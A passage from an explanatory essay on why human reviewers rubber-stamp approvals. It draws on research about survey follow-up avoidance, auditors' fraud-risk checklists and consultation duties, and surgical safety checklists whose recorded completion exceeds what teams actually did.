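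Acquiescence could produce the same gap. Perhaps people answer honestly in the interleafed format but start saying yes to everything when the grouped format gives them a long run of yes-or-no questions. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) tested this by comparing answers in a German telephone survey with administrative records. Acquiescence would lead people to say yes too often in the grouped format, whereas if they were avoiding follow-ups, they would say yes too rarely in the interleafed one. The results strongly supported avoidance and gave less support to acquiescence. This time the grouped format did produce more accurate answers, although the avoidance didn't always occur.

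The effect is modest. Bach and colleagues compared the two formats in four datasets from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, including the 2014 study. The share of filter questions that people answered yes to differed by 3 to 8 percentage points, or about one question per person in most of the surveys. The smallest gap, which fell just short of conventional significance, came from the American survey, where an interviewer was in the room. People who had been reluctant to take part, and so might be keener to finish, showed little sign of avoiding follow-ups more than anyone else. The habit therefore doesn't seem to be confined to a few unmotivated people whom an employer could screen out.

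In these surveys, answering "yes" takes more work, so people who avoid effort agree less. On an approval form, the effect depends on which answer opens the comment box. If objecting opens it, avoiding effort favours approval however the question is worded, so reversing the wording would reverse only the effect of acquiescence. Effort might even have the stronger effect among careful people. Acquiescence shifted answers by about 2.5 points on the better panel in the study by Cruz and colleagues, compared with a gap of 3 to 8 points in these surveys, but the surveys differ too much for this comparison to be more than suggestive.

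Small details of a form's design can make people more or less likely to avoid follow-up questions. Kreuter, Eckman and Tourangeau (2020), in *The Salience of Survey Burden and Its Effect on Response Behavior*, found that people said yes more often when the follow-up questions varied slightly and felt less repetitive. People said yes less often when a web page greyed out the questions that a "no" had made unnecessary. An approval form that opens a large empty comment box as soon as reviewers start to object similarly shows them that they can save time by approving.

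However, a more tiresome survey doesn't always make people avoid answers that lead to more questions. Daikeler, Bach and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated Misreporting in Smartphone Surveys*, randomly assigned 3,517 members of a German panel to answer on a computer or on a smartphone, where surveys are more tiresome. The smartphone users said yes to just as many filter questions, but gave worse answers to the follow-ups. On a review form, the equivalent would be reviewers objecting just as often but writing less useful comments.

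Experience with a form doesn't always make people's answers worse. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of her research, describes a study of more than 10,000 people who took part in four waves of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. They could have learned which answers triggered more questions, but the quality of their answers tended to rise from wave to wave. A professional reviewer who has filled in the same form for years has therefore not necessarily learned to choose the answers that take less work.

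### A duty to consult

In auditing, objecting sometimes means calling in a specialist. A Dutch auditing standard from 2007 requires auditors who find signs of fraud to consult a technical expert in their firm. An auditor who wants to avoid the delay may be tempted to treat the signs as minor. Asare and Wright suggested in 2004 that auditors might lower their assessment of fraud risk for this reason.

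*The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment* (Gold, Knechel and Wallage, 2010) reports two experiments, with 208 Dutch audit managers and partners, on how a duty to consult an expert affects judgement. The auditors read about a furniture company whose stock records didn't add up. The warehouse manager hinted that someone had manipulated them, while the finance chief blamed a new computer system. Some auditors read that they had to consult an expert and follow the advice, while others read that both were optional. All of them then estimated the probability that the problem indicated material fraud and that they would consult.

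| | Strict duty | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud risk, experiment 1 | 65.6% | 58.1% |
| Fraud risk, experiment 2 | 69.0% | 59.8% |
| Chance of consulting, experiment 1 | 72.8% | 60.5% |
| Chance of consulting, experiment 2 | 82.1% | 57.7% |

The strict duty raised the reported risk of fraud, the opposite of what the effort rule predicts, though the difference in the first experiment was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Gold and colleagues think auditors who expected to consult raised their risk estimates to justify doing so. In their analysis, the effect of the duty on risk estimates disappeared once they controlled for each auditor's willingness to consult. That fits their explanation, but the auditors gave both answers in the same sitting, so the analysis can't establish which judgement influenced the other.

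A likely reason for the reversal is that consulting an expert can be a relief. The expert shares the responsibility if the judgement turns out to be wrong, and a mandatory consultation is a good excuse for missing a deadline. Call the value of this relief s. The reviewer then objects when

p·B > k − s

The threshold is 10% instead of 40% when B is 10, k is 4 and s is 3. An escalation process that hands the problem to someone else may therefore encourage objections even if it involves more paperwork, whereas a comment box leaves the reviewer to deal with the problem.

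The experiment also made k unusually small, because Gold and colleagues didn't mention the burden of consulting, and saying that one would probably consult takes no work. The best evidence of what happens when the burden is real comes from the second experiment, which gave auditors either eight days or three months to finish. Under the tight deadline, partners and senior managers gave lower estimates of fraud risk, while more junior managers gave higher ones. Partners are responsible for overruns, so they had the most to lose from a delay. These differences are weak evidence because they were significant only at the 10% level and come from splitting a small sample by rank.

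The published version, *The Effect of the Strictness of Consultation Requirements* (2012), covers 163 auditors and qualifies the finding about consultation. The strict duty made auditors more likely to consult only when the client already showed strong warning signs. It still raised their estimate of the probability that a sign of fraud was present. Gold and colleagues worry mainly that auditors who overstate risk will do unnecessary work. For someone worried about rubber-stamping, overstating risk is the less dangerous mistake, but the evidence about the client did not justify the change in judgement.

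### Asking for a reason either way

If unequal effort is the problem, one remedy is to make approval cost something too, for instance by requiring a written reason for every verdict. Let a be the work of approving. The reviewer now objects when

p·B > k − a

and on the form where k is 4, setting a at 3 brings the threshold back down from 40% to 10%. Setting a equal to k would bring it to zero, which can't be right, since nobody should object to everything that isn't certainly sound. But a false objection has costs that this simple rule leaves out, such as delay and an annoyed colleague. Equal effort removes the reviewer's convenience from the decision and lets those other costs determine the threshold.

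No experiment seems to have directly tested requiring reasons for approval. The closest parallel is a survey in which everyone answers every question. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes this as an alternative to letting people skip questions about drugs they say they haven't used. It removes the reward for denying drug use and prevents bystanders from guessing who uses drugs by the length of the interview, but it burdens respondents with questions that don't apply to them.

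Requiring reasons for approvals as well as objections would add a lot of work, because most items get approved. In the example with k at 4, the reviewer objects to 85 items in 1,000. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, the objections take about 43 minutes, and reasons for the 915 approvals would take another 7.6 hours. Reading 1,000 items takes about 15 hours at the roughly 55 seconds that the crowdworkers spent on each emissions table, so the rule would add about half as much time again. If the reviewer doesn't get those extra hours, they will have to spend less time reading, which could lead to the rubber-stamping that the form was meant to prevent.

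Reviewers might also paste "looks fine" into every box. The poor follow-up answers from smartphone users suggest that people can respond to a request for more detail without giving much. A better version would ask for something short that a reviewer can't give without looking. For the emissions tables, reviewers could enter the row and column of the right figure, whether or not the AI's figure matched. That takes a few seconds and would draw attention to errors where the AI had read the wrong cell. It would help less with errors that depend on understanding the rules.

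The other approach is to make objecting less work. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another group correct the ones that get flagged, so that nobody has to do extra work because of their own verdict. A single reviewer could get some of the same benefit by giving all the verdicts first and explaining the objections afterwards, as in the grouped survey format, but memory is a problem. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2018) reports on 59 US Census Bureau interviews about household spending. Some people who got the follow-ups later couldn't remember having said yes, even after a reminder, and others answered about the wrong purchase. Of the 15 people who tried both formats, ten strongly preferred to give the details straight away. A reviewer who flags 20 items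 and returns to them an hour later may have to read them all again.

Overseers also object more often when objecting takes less work. In the worked example, lowering k from 4 to 1 leads them to catch 27 more faults per 1,000 items and make 104 more false objections, so the people who handle objections have to look at almost five extra items for each extra fault caught.

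## Do audit checklists make auditors less alert to fraud?

A fraud-risk checklist is a list of warning signs, such as heavy debt or a board that one family controls. An auditor marks each sign as present or absent, then rates the overall risk that managers have deliberately misstated the company's accounts. The rating guides how much the auditor tests and where, so an auditor who rates the risk too low may test too little and approve false accounts.

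In two well-known experiments, auditors with a checklist rated a fraudulent company as less risky than auditors without one did. A tendency to answer "yes" or to save effort can't easily explain this, because "yes" on these checklists counts against the company and takes no longer to tick than "no".

### How the lists spread

American auditors already used such lists in the 1980s, but a 1997 standard from the accountants' institute, SAS No. 82, made them more important. It required auditors to plan their work around an initial assessment of fraud risk. Auditors responded by devising long checklists of suspicious behaviour, according to the Brigham Young University press release *Accounting policy proposals won't help catch future Enrons*.

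SAS No. 82 listed 25 risk factors. Its 2002 successor, SAS No. 99, lists 42 (Moyes, 2007, *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99*). The newer standard also sorts them by the "fraud triangle", a theory that fraud tends to occur when people have an incentive, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets them justify it to themselves.

A longer checklist isn't necessarily better. In a 1986 study, Albrecht and Romney compared audits with and without fraud on 87 red flags, according to a literature review in the American Accounting Association's *The Auditor's Report* (2001). Only about a third were significant predictors of fraud. Many of those concerned the managers personally, such as executives living beyond their means.

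### Two experiments in which checklists did harm

In 1989 Pincus asked 137 auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a company from its accounts and background. Some assessed a fraudulent company and others an honest one, and only some had a red-flags questionnaire. The American Accounting Association reports that questionnaire users considered a more comprehensive and more uniform set of fraud indicators. But they gave the fraudulent company lower risk ratings than auditors without the questionnaire did. For the honest company, the questionnaire made no significant difference, according to Wood in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*.

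With the questionnaire, auditors' ratings fell only for the fraudulent company, which brought the two companies' ratings closer together. If the questionnaire had simply made auditors less suspicious overall, ratings should have fallen for both. This suggests that auditors became less able to tell a fraudulent company from an honest one, not just less suspicious. But ratings of the honest company may already have been too low to fall much further. And with only one fraudulent company, the result may depend on how well its warning signs matched the questionnaire.

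Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, used a real case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which the eye-care firm Bausch & Lomb had recorded fictitious sales. The 69 auditors rated the company's fraud risk and then designed an audit programme, the list of tests they would carry out. Some of them had a risk checklist built on the categories of the auditing standard SAS No. 82. Whether or not they had the checklist, some were given a standard audit programme to start from and the rest had to write their own.

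The auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower. Those with the standard programme designed weaker tests for fraud, measured against a benchmark that a panel of experts validated. They were also no more willing to call in a fraud specialist, which could have helped make up for a weak plan.

The experiment split 69 auditors into four groups of only about 17 each. They all assessed the same fraudulent company, so the results can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones or less suspicious of every company. If it reduced suspicion of honest companies just as much, it might even save some unnecessary work.

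A lower risk rating also isn't an approval, because the auditor still has to carry out the audit. Asare and Wright found that auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better tests. They were more inclined to consult a fraud specialist, however, so a low rating may mean in practice that nobody consults one. In the Dutch experiment on consultation, a strict duty to consult went with higher ratings. The result for the standard programme is more worrying than the checklist result because it concerns the tests themselves.

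### How a list could lower suspicion

Perhaps auditors look only for what is on the list. Pincus suggested that questionnaire users may have considered fewer relevant signs than the others did. But they covered more indicators overall, so this explanation seems unlikely unless the questionnaire left out the most telling signs. *Auditors' memory for documented evidence* (2002) offers some support for the general idea, because it found that auditors later recognised evidence they had documented more often than evidence they had not. Signs that aren't on a checklist may therefore be easier to forget. But auditors who filled in a checklist gave much the same risk ratings as those who wrote notes, even though the notes contained a higher proportion of fraud indicators and the checklist users spent less time on the evidence.

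Pincus also suggested that auditors without a questionnaire concentrated on the bad signs, while those with one weighed a more balanced set of good, neutral and bad signs. A balanced set can mislead people if they average the evidence when they should add it up.

Suppose that 2% of companies are fraudulent, which is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that a certain red flag appears in 50% of fraudulent companies and 10% of honest ones, so it is five times as common where there is fraud. An auditor who sees the flag should multiply the odds by five:

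odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of fraudulent companies with the sign ÷ share of honest companies with it)

Two independent flags of this strength bring the odds of fraud to 25 to 49, or a 34% chance. If the auditor then learns that the company has cancelled one of its paid holidays, the chance stays at 34%, because fraudulent and honest companies do this equally often.

An auditor who averages the answers on a checklist can give too little weight to the alarming ones. If an alarming sign feels like an 8 on a scale from 0 to 9 and a harmless one feels like a 4, two alarming signs alone average 8. On a 19-item checklist with two alarming answers and 17 harmless ones, the average is 4.4, and the company seems quite ordinary. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information.

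Some "no" answers on a checklist are evidence against fraud, however. The absence of the flag in the example should lower the odds of fraud, because 50% of fraudulent companies lack it but 90% of honest ones do. A checklist user who becomes less suspicious after a run of such answers may be reasoning correctly. But the absence of flags that don't predict fraud shouldn't reassure anyone, and by Albrecht and Romney's count, most flags are of this kind.

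Completing a checklist might also make auditors feel that they have investigated enough. To study how auditors decide when to stop, White and Harding, in *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, asked experienced auditors to think aloud while they looked for the main risks at a client. Some stop when they have covered a mental list of items, while others build up a picture of the business and stop when nothing in it seems odd. Auditors who relied more on such a picture tended to find more of the significant risks, although relying on it didn't change what evidence they collected.

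The researchers also made a checklist available. Most auditors ignored it, and a few used it to review their work at the end. So making a checklist available doesn't by itself cause auditors to stop investigating early. It might still do so when a firm makes the checklist compulsory and checks that every box is ticked.

### The cancelled holiday

Wood tested whether checklists make dilution worse. She theorized that auditors compare a client with their mental picture of a typical fraudulent company, and that any detail that doesn't match, even an irrelevant one, makes fraud seem less likely. A list of red flags describes that picture explicitly, so it might encourage auditors to make this comparison.

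The participants were 140 senior auditors from four of the largest firms, with about three years' experience on average. They read about Wordsworth, an invented publisher of college textbooks. In the high-risk version, much of the managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers received a fixed salary and six of the seven directors were outsiders. Half of the versions also contained six facts that a panel of partners and managers had confirmed beforehand were irrelevant to fraud, including the cancelled holiday and a fall in local property taxes. Some participants filled in a 19-item checklist as they read. Everyone rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher).

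| | Low-risk version | High-risk version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 7.00 | 1.42 |
| Checklist, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 6.50 | 1.68 |
| No checklist, relevant facts only | 5.61 | 6.07 | 0.46 |
| No checklist, irrelevant facts added | 5.37 | 6.60 | 1.23 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points, while the other auditors' ratings rose by 0.15. Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgement. The difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

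The same ratings also support a more favorable view of the checklist. Real audits are full of irrelevant facts, so the rows that include them are the most realistic. In those rows, checklist users rated the high-risk company almost the same as the other auditors did (6.50 against 6.60) and were less concerned about the low-risk one. With or without irrelevant facts, the gap between the two companies' ratings was wider among checklist users, as one would expect if the checklist helped them tell the companies apart. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a p of about 0.11 for this wider gap, so it may be due to chance, but it is not the pattern Pincus found.

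About a third of the dilution result also comes from auditors without a checklist, whose ratings rose by 0.53 points when they saw irrelevant facts about a high-risk company. Dilution would have lowered these ratings, as earlier studies found, so the rise may be noise in groups of only 15. Experience may matter too, since Wood cites a 1999 study by Shelton in which irrelevant facts swayed senior auditors but not partners or experienced managers. Senior auditors are usually the first to fill in the checklist.

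### Rating the parts before the whole

Mark Zimbelman, a researcher in the BYU press release, thought the checklists of the late 1990s drew too much attention to executives' character. An auditor who sees that the boss is active in church and community work may overlook a million-dollar sales bonus. Auditors do seem to give character a lot of weight. Those surveyed by Moyes considered flags about attitude more effective than flags about incentives or opportunities.

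One remedy is for auditors to rate the three parts of the fraud triangle (attitude, incentive and opportunity) separately before rating the overall risk. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, tested whether this would help 52 audit managers notice incentives and opportunities for fraud even when the client's executives seemed honest.

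When managers rated the parts first, their overall ratings responded more to incentives and opportunities, but only when these indicated low risk. When they indicated high risk, both methods worked equally well. Separate ratings therefore helped managers recognise low-risk clients but didn't make them more suspicious of high-risk ones, which in signal detection terms would mean fewer false objections but no fewer missed faults.

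The researchers suggest that a separate question about attitude made managers trust the honest-seeming executives even more, which cancelled out the extra attention to incentives and opportunities when the client was dangerous. With a safe client, attitude, incentives and opportunities all indicated little risk of fraud. Zimbelman argues that the firm could catch more fraud if it spent the time saved on safe clients on other audits.

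Later work has not settled the matter. *Different Approaches to Fraud Risk Assessment and Their Implications on Audit Planning* found that separate ratings made auditors more sensitive to the difference between high and low risk. *The Influence of Judgment Decomposition on Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments* (Simon, Smith and Zimbelman, 2018) studied a different split, between how likely a risk is and how large it would be, and described trade-offs.

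In a 1997 experiment by Zimbelman, summarised by the American Accounting Association, auditors who rated the risk of fraud separately from the risk of honest error spent longer reading the red flags and budgeted more hours for testing. But they added hours whether the fraud risk was high or low, and they did not choose different tests. This looks more like a general shift toward caution than greater sensitivity to fraud.

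### When the checklist is about something else

The closest evidence on approval itself comes from a different kind of checklist, the disclosure checklist, which covers whether a company's accounts contain all the information the rules require, not whether the accounting is any good. In *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013) gave 55 auditors at a large Dutch firm two cases of aggressive but legal accounting. In one, the company understated its profit by writing down a patent. In the other, it increased its profit by the way it booked revenue from a construction contract. Some of the auditors had to complete a disclosure checklist before judging whether the accounting was acceptable.

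Auditors with the checklist rated the patent case an average of 6.22 for acceptability on an 11-point scale, compared with 4.21 for auditors without it. For the construction contract, the averages were 5.78 and 4.21. These differences are large, given that the checklist contained no information about the question. They were larger when the company's management had hired the auditor than when an independent committee had.

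Filling in the checklist seems to have mattered more than the answers. The auditors marked two or three items per case as missing, on average, so they were not looking at fully ticked lists, and the number they marked did not correlate with how acceptable they found the accounting. The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017), attributes the effect to "a less critical state of mind". If so, the auditors were unaware of it, since those with the checklist felt just as objective as those without.

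The experiment shows that completing a form about one thing can make reviewers more willing to approve another. That might be a reason for an organisation to ask for the difficult judgement before the routine checklist. The experiment doesn't show that the checklist led auditors into error, because the cases were ambiguous by design and a more lenient verdict could be defensible. Both cases involved aggressive accounting, so it also can't show whether the checklist would have made auditors more lenient toward ordinary accounting.

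### Finding the signs and weighing them

Other checklists have helped auditors find problems. van Rinsum and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Bierstaker and Thibodeau in which auditors with a questionnaire about internal controls found more weaknesses than auditors without one. This fits with Pincus's finding that questionnaire users covered more indicators. Checklists seem to help auditors examine the evidence, but problems may start when auditors have to combine what they have found into one judgement.

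If that's right, a list should work better when something other than the auditor's intuition combines its items. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke tested this in 1997. According to the American Accounting Association, auditors whose model suggested a risk rating did better than those with a plain checklist or no aid. Those who used an expert system, a program that questioned them and discussed the case, did best, and their plans for further work matched their risk ratings more closely. In this study, auditors with the plain checklist did no better or worse than those with no aid.

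In 2000 Bell and Carcello used 77 frauds and 305 audits of honest companies at the accounting firm KPMG to build a statistical model based on a handful of factors, including weak controls, rapid growth and evasive managers. The model flagged 80% of the frauds and 11% of the honest companies, which gives a d′ of 2.07 and a c of 0.19, nearly the same as for the careful reviewer on form A in the first worked example. But a fifth of the companies in the sample were fraudulent, far more than an auditor would normally meet. At the same rates, among 1,000 clients with ten frauds, the model would catch eight frauds and raise 109 false alarms. Models also tend to do worse on new cases than on the ones used to build them.

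Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) defend checklists in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, arguing that much of the criticism applies to generic lists that a single auditor weighs by intuition. They suggest that a list tailored to the client, with a formal rule for combining the answers, could do better than the experiments suggest. Wood's findings are more critical, but she similarly proposes either computing the first risk rating mechanically from the answers or having the senior auditor fill in the list and a more experienced manager judge the risk.

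Gaetanoq (2019), in *Conference Speaker*, reports an adviser to the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, as saying that the board wanted auditors to give up their checklist mentality and use more professional judgement. That may be good advice for finding risks that no list mentions, because auditors in White and Harding's study did well when they built up their own picture of the client. But the evidence favours using a formula to weigh the signs of fraud once auditors have found them.

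## Does a completed clinical checklist show that the checks were made?

Surgery offers a good test of whether a completed form shows that anyone did the checks, because observers and cameras can watch the same operation that the form describes. An audit checklist records one person's assessment of a company. A surgical checklist covers the work of a whole team, and often a single nurse ticks the boxes on everyone's behalf. (Examiners also use checklists to grade clinicians' skill, but this one only covers whether the team took certain safety steps.)

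### Nineteen items at three pauses

The WHO introduced its surgical checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team is supposed to go through aloud at three pauses.

The sign-in comes before the anaesthetic, while the patient can still answer questions. A nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body. They also ask about allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding, so the right equipment is ready.

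Everyone in the room takes part in the time-out, just before the first incision. They give their names and roles and confirm the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. Anaesthetists and nurses raise any concerns, and the team confirms that the patient, if they need antibiotics, has had them within the past hour.

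At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that all needles, sponges and instruments are accounted for and that any tissue sample has the right label. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

Some checklist items concern facts, such as whether the sponge count is complete. Others are meant to start a conversation, and a tick beside one of these can show at most that someone spoke.

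### Eight hospitals and a province

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known evidence for the checklist. It covers eight hospitals in eight countries, from the United States to Tanzania, where the researchers introduced the checklist. The best-known evidence against it is *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014). Ontario had told its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one within about two years. Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals started using a checklist.

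| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Compliance | All six tracked safety steps: 34% to 57% of patients | Hospitals' own reports of checklist use: mostly 99% or 100% |

The study with the better results has the lower compliance figure, although the two figures measure different things. Haynes and colleagues tracked six steps, including giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Even with the checklist, staff missed at least one of the six for more than two in five patients, yet complications fell by about a third.

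At one hospital in a poorer country, the improvement is easy to explain. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At one hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though teams already took all six steps for 94% of patients and that share did not change. The new team briefings may have helped there, although the researchers couldn't measure how consistently teams held them. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied. Having a data collector in the operating room did not explain the improvement, but staff knew about the study whether or not one was present.

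In Ontario, the odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). This interval rules out anything close to the halving in the first study, but it includes smaller benefits. Ontario also had less room to improve, since its death rate before the checklist was already below the rate the eight hospitals achieved with it.

Defenders of the checklist replied that Ontario's hospitals had not really used it. In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted the compliance figures. Another problem is that the figures cover the first half of 2013. The last hospital in the study adopted its checklist in September 2010, so the figures describe a period well after the deaths and complications that the researchers counted.

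Urbach and colleagues, responding to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), noted that few people had considered that the checklist might not work. North American hospitals had required many of its steps for years. They also argued that before-and-after studies tend to exaggerate benefits. For example, teams often skip the checklist in emergencies, so a study that counts only patients with a completed checklist leaves out many of those most likely to die. That objection doesn't apply to the eight-hospital study, which enrolled patients in sequence whether or not the team completed the checklist, but both studies still have the general weakness of a before-and-after design.

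It is unclear whether better use of the checklist would have saved lives in Ontario, but it is easier to find out whether records like Ontario's overstate how much teams actually check.

### The record and the video

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the checks recorded with the checks made. They watched video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital and looked up the checklist for each in the patient's electronic record. The hospital's version had 28 items, and a nurse ticked them on a computer. The researchers counted an item as complete if somebody said it aloud at the right stage. By that standard teams completed 47% of the items, but the nurses had ticked 89%.

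| Item | On video | Ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at the time-out | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon reviews critical steps | 69% | 91% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% |
| Patient correctly positioned | 0% | 96% |
| Needle, sponge and instrument count, at the sign-out | 42% | 100% |

(The last row leaves out operations with no sign-out on video or in the record.)

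The video figures understate how much work the teams did. They counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but usually too early for the researchers to accept the count as part of the sign-out. They also checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, without announcing it. But the checklist asks people to share information at set moments, and the record did not reliably show whether they had.

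The published totals can also be used to check whether a tick was evidence that the surgeon had reviewed the critical steps. The surgeon did so in 31 of the 45 operations. The nurse ticked the item in 29 of those 31, and in 12 of the 14 where the surgeon skipped the review. If an empty box counts as an objection, nurses objected in 14% of the operations where the surgeon skipped the review and in 6% of those where the surgeon did it. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.45, compared with 2.12 for the careful reviewer in the earlier examples, and a leaning (c) of about 1.29, strongly toward approval. With so few operations, the difference between 14% and 6% could be due to chance.

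Nurses seem to have ticked items in blocks. In 31 operations they ticked nearly every sign-in item. In the other 14 they left most of the anaesthetists' items blank, perhaps because they had not seen those checks and didn't want to vouch for them. Nurses also left some items blank when the check had been made. At the sign-in, somebody confirmed the patient's identity in all 45 operations, but the nurse ticked the item in only 39.

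This was one operating room in one hospital, but studies elsewhere have found similar gaps. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) examined a children's hospital whose records showed that teams completed the pre-incision checks in 100% of operations. But the teams did most of the individual items incorrectly or not at all, according to the summary in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015). The Colorado paper also describes a British study of 294 operations, in which hospital audits indicated that teams used the checklist 95% of the time, but observers found that they shared all the required information only 55% of the time.

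The Colorado study covered 854 operations at ten hospitals. In an earlier survey of Colorado hospitals, more than 90% of respondents said they used the checklist. Operating-room staff secretly observed their colleagues for the study, which made people less likely to change their behaviour. Teams almost always confirmed the patient and the procedure (95% to 99%), but only 39% discussed the anaesthetist's concerns, 30% introduced themselves, 19% discussed blood loss and 16% discussed how long the operation would take.

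Some of these omissions were probably harmless. People who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves, and a surgeon may see no reason to discuss blood loss before a routine hernia repair. But a tick for the whole checklist wouldn't show whether an omission was sensible or dangerous.

The evidence closest to Ontario's adoption of the checklist comes from interviews in 2011 with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), several interviewees admitted that staff marked checklists as complete when they weren't. One surgeon said that completing some part of the checklist was enough for it to count. Only a small share of those invited took part, and people with complaints may have been more willing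 to talk. Even so, the interviews and the observational studies together make it likely that Ontario's figures overstated real use, though they don't show that incomplete use is why deaths didn't fall.

### Ticking before the operation

*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) draws on 185 hours of observation of 51 operations between 2017 and 2019 at a large Canadian teaching hospital, which had to report its checklist compliance. Nurses often ticked all the boxes on the checklist before the surgeon had made an incision. They agreed that "we never do debriefs", meaning the final pause, but they had always ticked the box for it.

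This was a reasonable response to the system. An empty box produced an error report, sometimes weeks later, which went to whoever had finished the record. That nurse had to explain it, but might not have been in the room at the time. By then, nobody could remember what had happened, and asking the surgeon could lead to an unpleasant exchange. The form offered "no" as an answer but highlighted "yes" in red, and most nurses didn't regard "no" as a real option. Some thought they couldn't complete the record without answering "yes".

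The nurses had little reason to object under the effort rule described earlier. Objecting took extra work, including justifying the answer to a manager and perhaps confronting a senior colleague, and brought the nurse almost no benefit. Nurses also had no authority to make a surgeon hold the discussion. By the time they could honestly answer "no" about the final pause, the operation was over.

A nurse who ticks a box before the check is made has rubber-stamped it in the strict sense, but has not necessarily been careless about the patient. The compliance form was separate from the checklist, so a team could still hold a thorough time-out after the nurse had recorded it as done.

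### Doing an item and paying attention to it

A team can also say every item aloud without thinking about any of them. Periop Leader summarises a study of 591 operations that distinguished adherence (going through the items before the incision) from fidelity (completing them purposefully). Delays later occurred in 110 of the operations, usually because equipment was missing or faulty.

| | Operations with a delay | Operations without a delay |
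|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Fidelity | 77.1% | 80.5% |

Adherence was about the same in operations with and without delays, but fidelity was lower in those with delays. A team that discusses equipment properly may discover that something is missing before operating. But the difference in fidelity is only 3.4 percentage points, and a disorganised team might both rush the checklist and forget its equipment. The study gives some reason to measure attention, but it doesn't show that attention prevented the delays.

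A comparison of two neighbouring New Zealand hospitals shows that completing more of the checklist doesn't guarantee more attention. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013) observed 100 operations at each hospital for *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*. One hospital had taken part in the original WHO study, and the other had introduced the checklist independently.

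| | Hospital in the WHO study | Neighbouring hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 96% | 31% |
| Time-out | 99% | 48% |
| Sign-out | 22% | 9% |

The first hospital did far better on this count, at most five years after its trial. But when the second hospital held a sign-in or time-out, it was more likely to engage at least two of the three professional groups (surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses). All three groups shared the job of leading the checklist there, whereas nurses always led it at the first hospital. A ranking by compliance would put the first hospital on top but wouldn't reflect what the second did better, though better engagement doesn't help patients whose team skips the checks.

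Attention is harder to measure than completion. In Colorado, observers gave their impressions. Only 71% reported that physicians took an active part, and 9% reported that most of the team didn't pay attention. The Copenhagen researchers counted how many people stopped other tasks during each pause. On average, 86% stopped at the sign-in, 77% at the time-out and 66% at the sign-out. The sign-in figure may be too high, because people came and went so much that the researchers measured attention only when someone asked for the patient's identity.

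### Why teams skip the last pause

Teams skip the sign-out far more than the other pauses. For *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (2019), Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues watched 72 time-outs and 32 occasions for a sign-out at the University Hospital Basel. Teams completed nearly every time-out item at least 96% of the time, but held a correct sign-out on only 7 of the 32 occasions. On the other 25, the surgeon or nurses had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy with the patient.

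Before an incision, the whole team has to be in the room because nobody can start without the others. By the end of the operation, they have different jobs to do. The surgeon can leave while a junior colleague closes the wound, the anaesthetist is waking the patient, and the nurses are preparing for the next operation. If the team holds the sign-out, the checklist's last step, earlier, the surgeon is still there but the final count may not be complete. Reminding people that the sign-out matters won't solve this scheduling problem.

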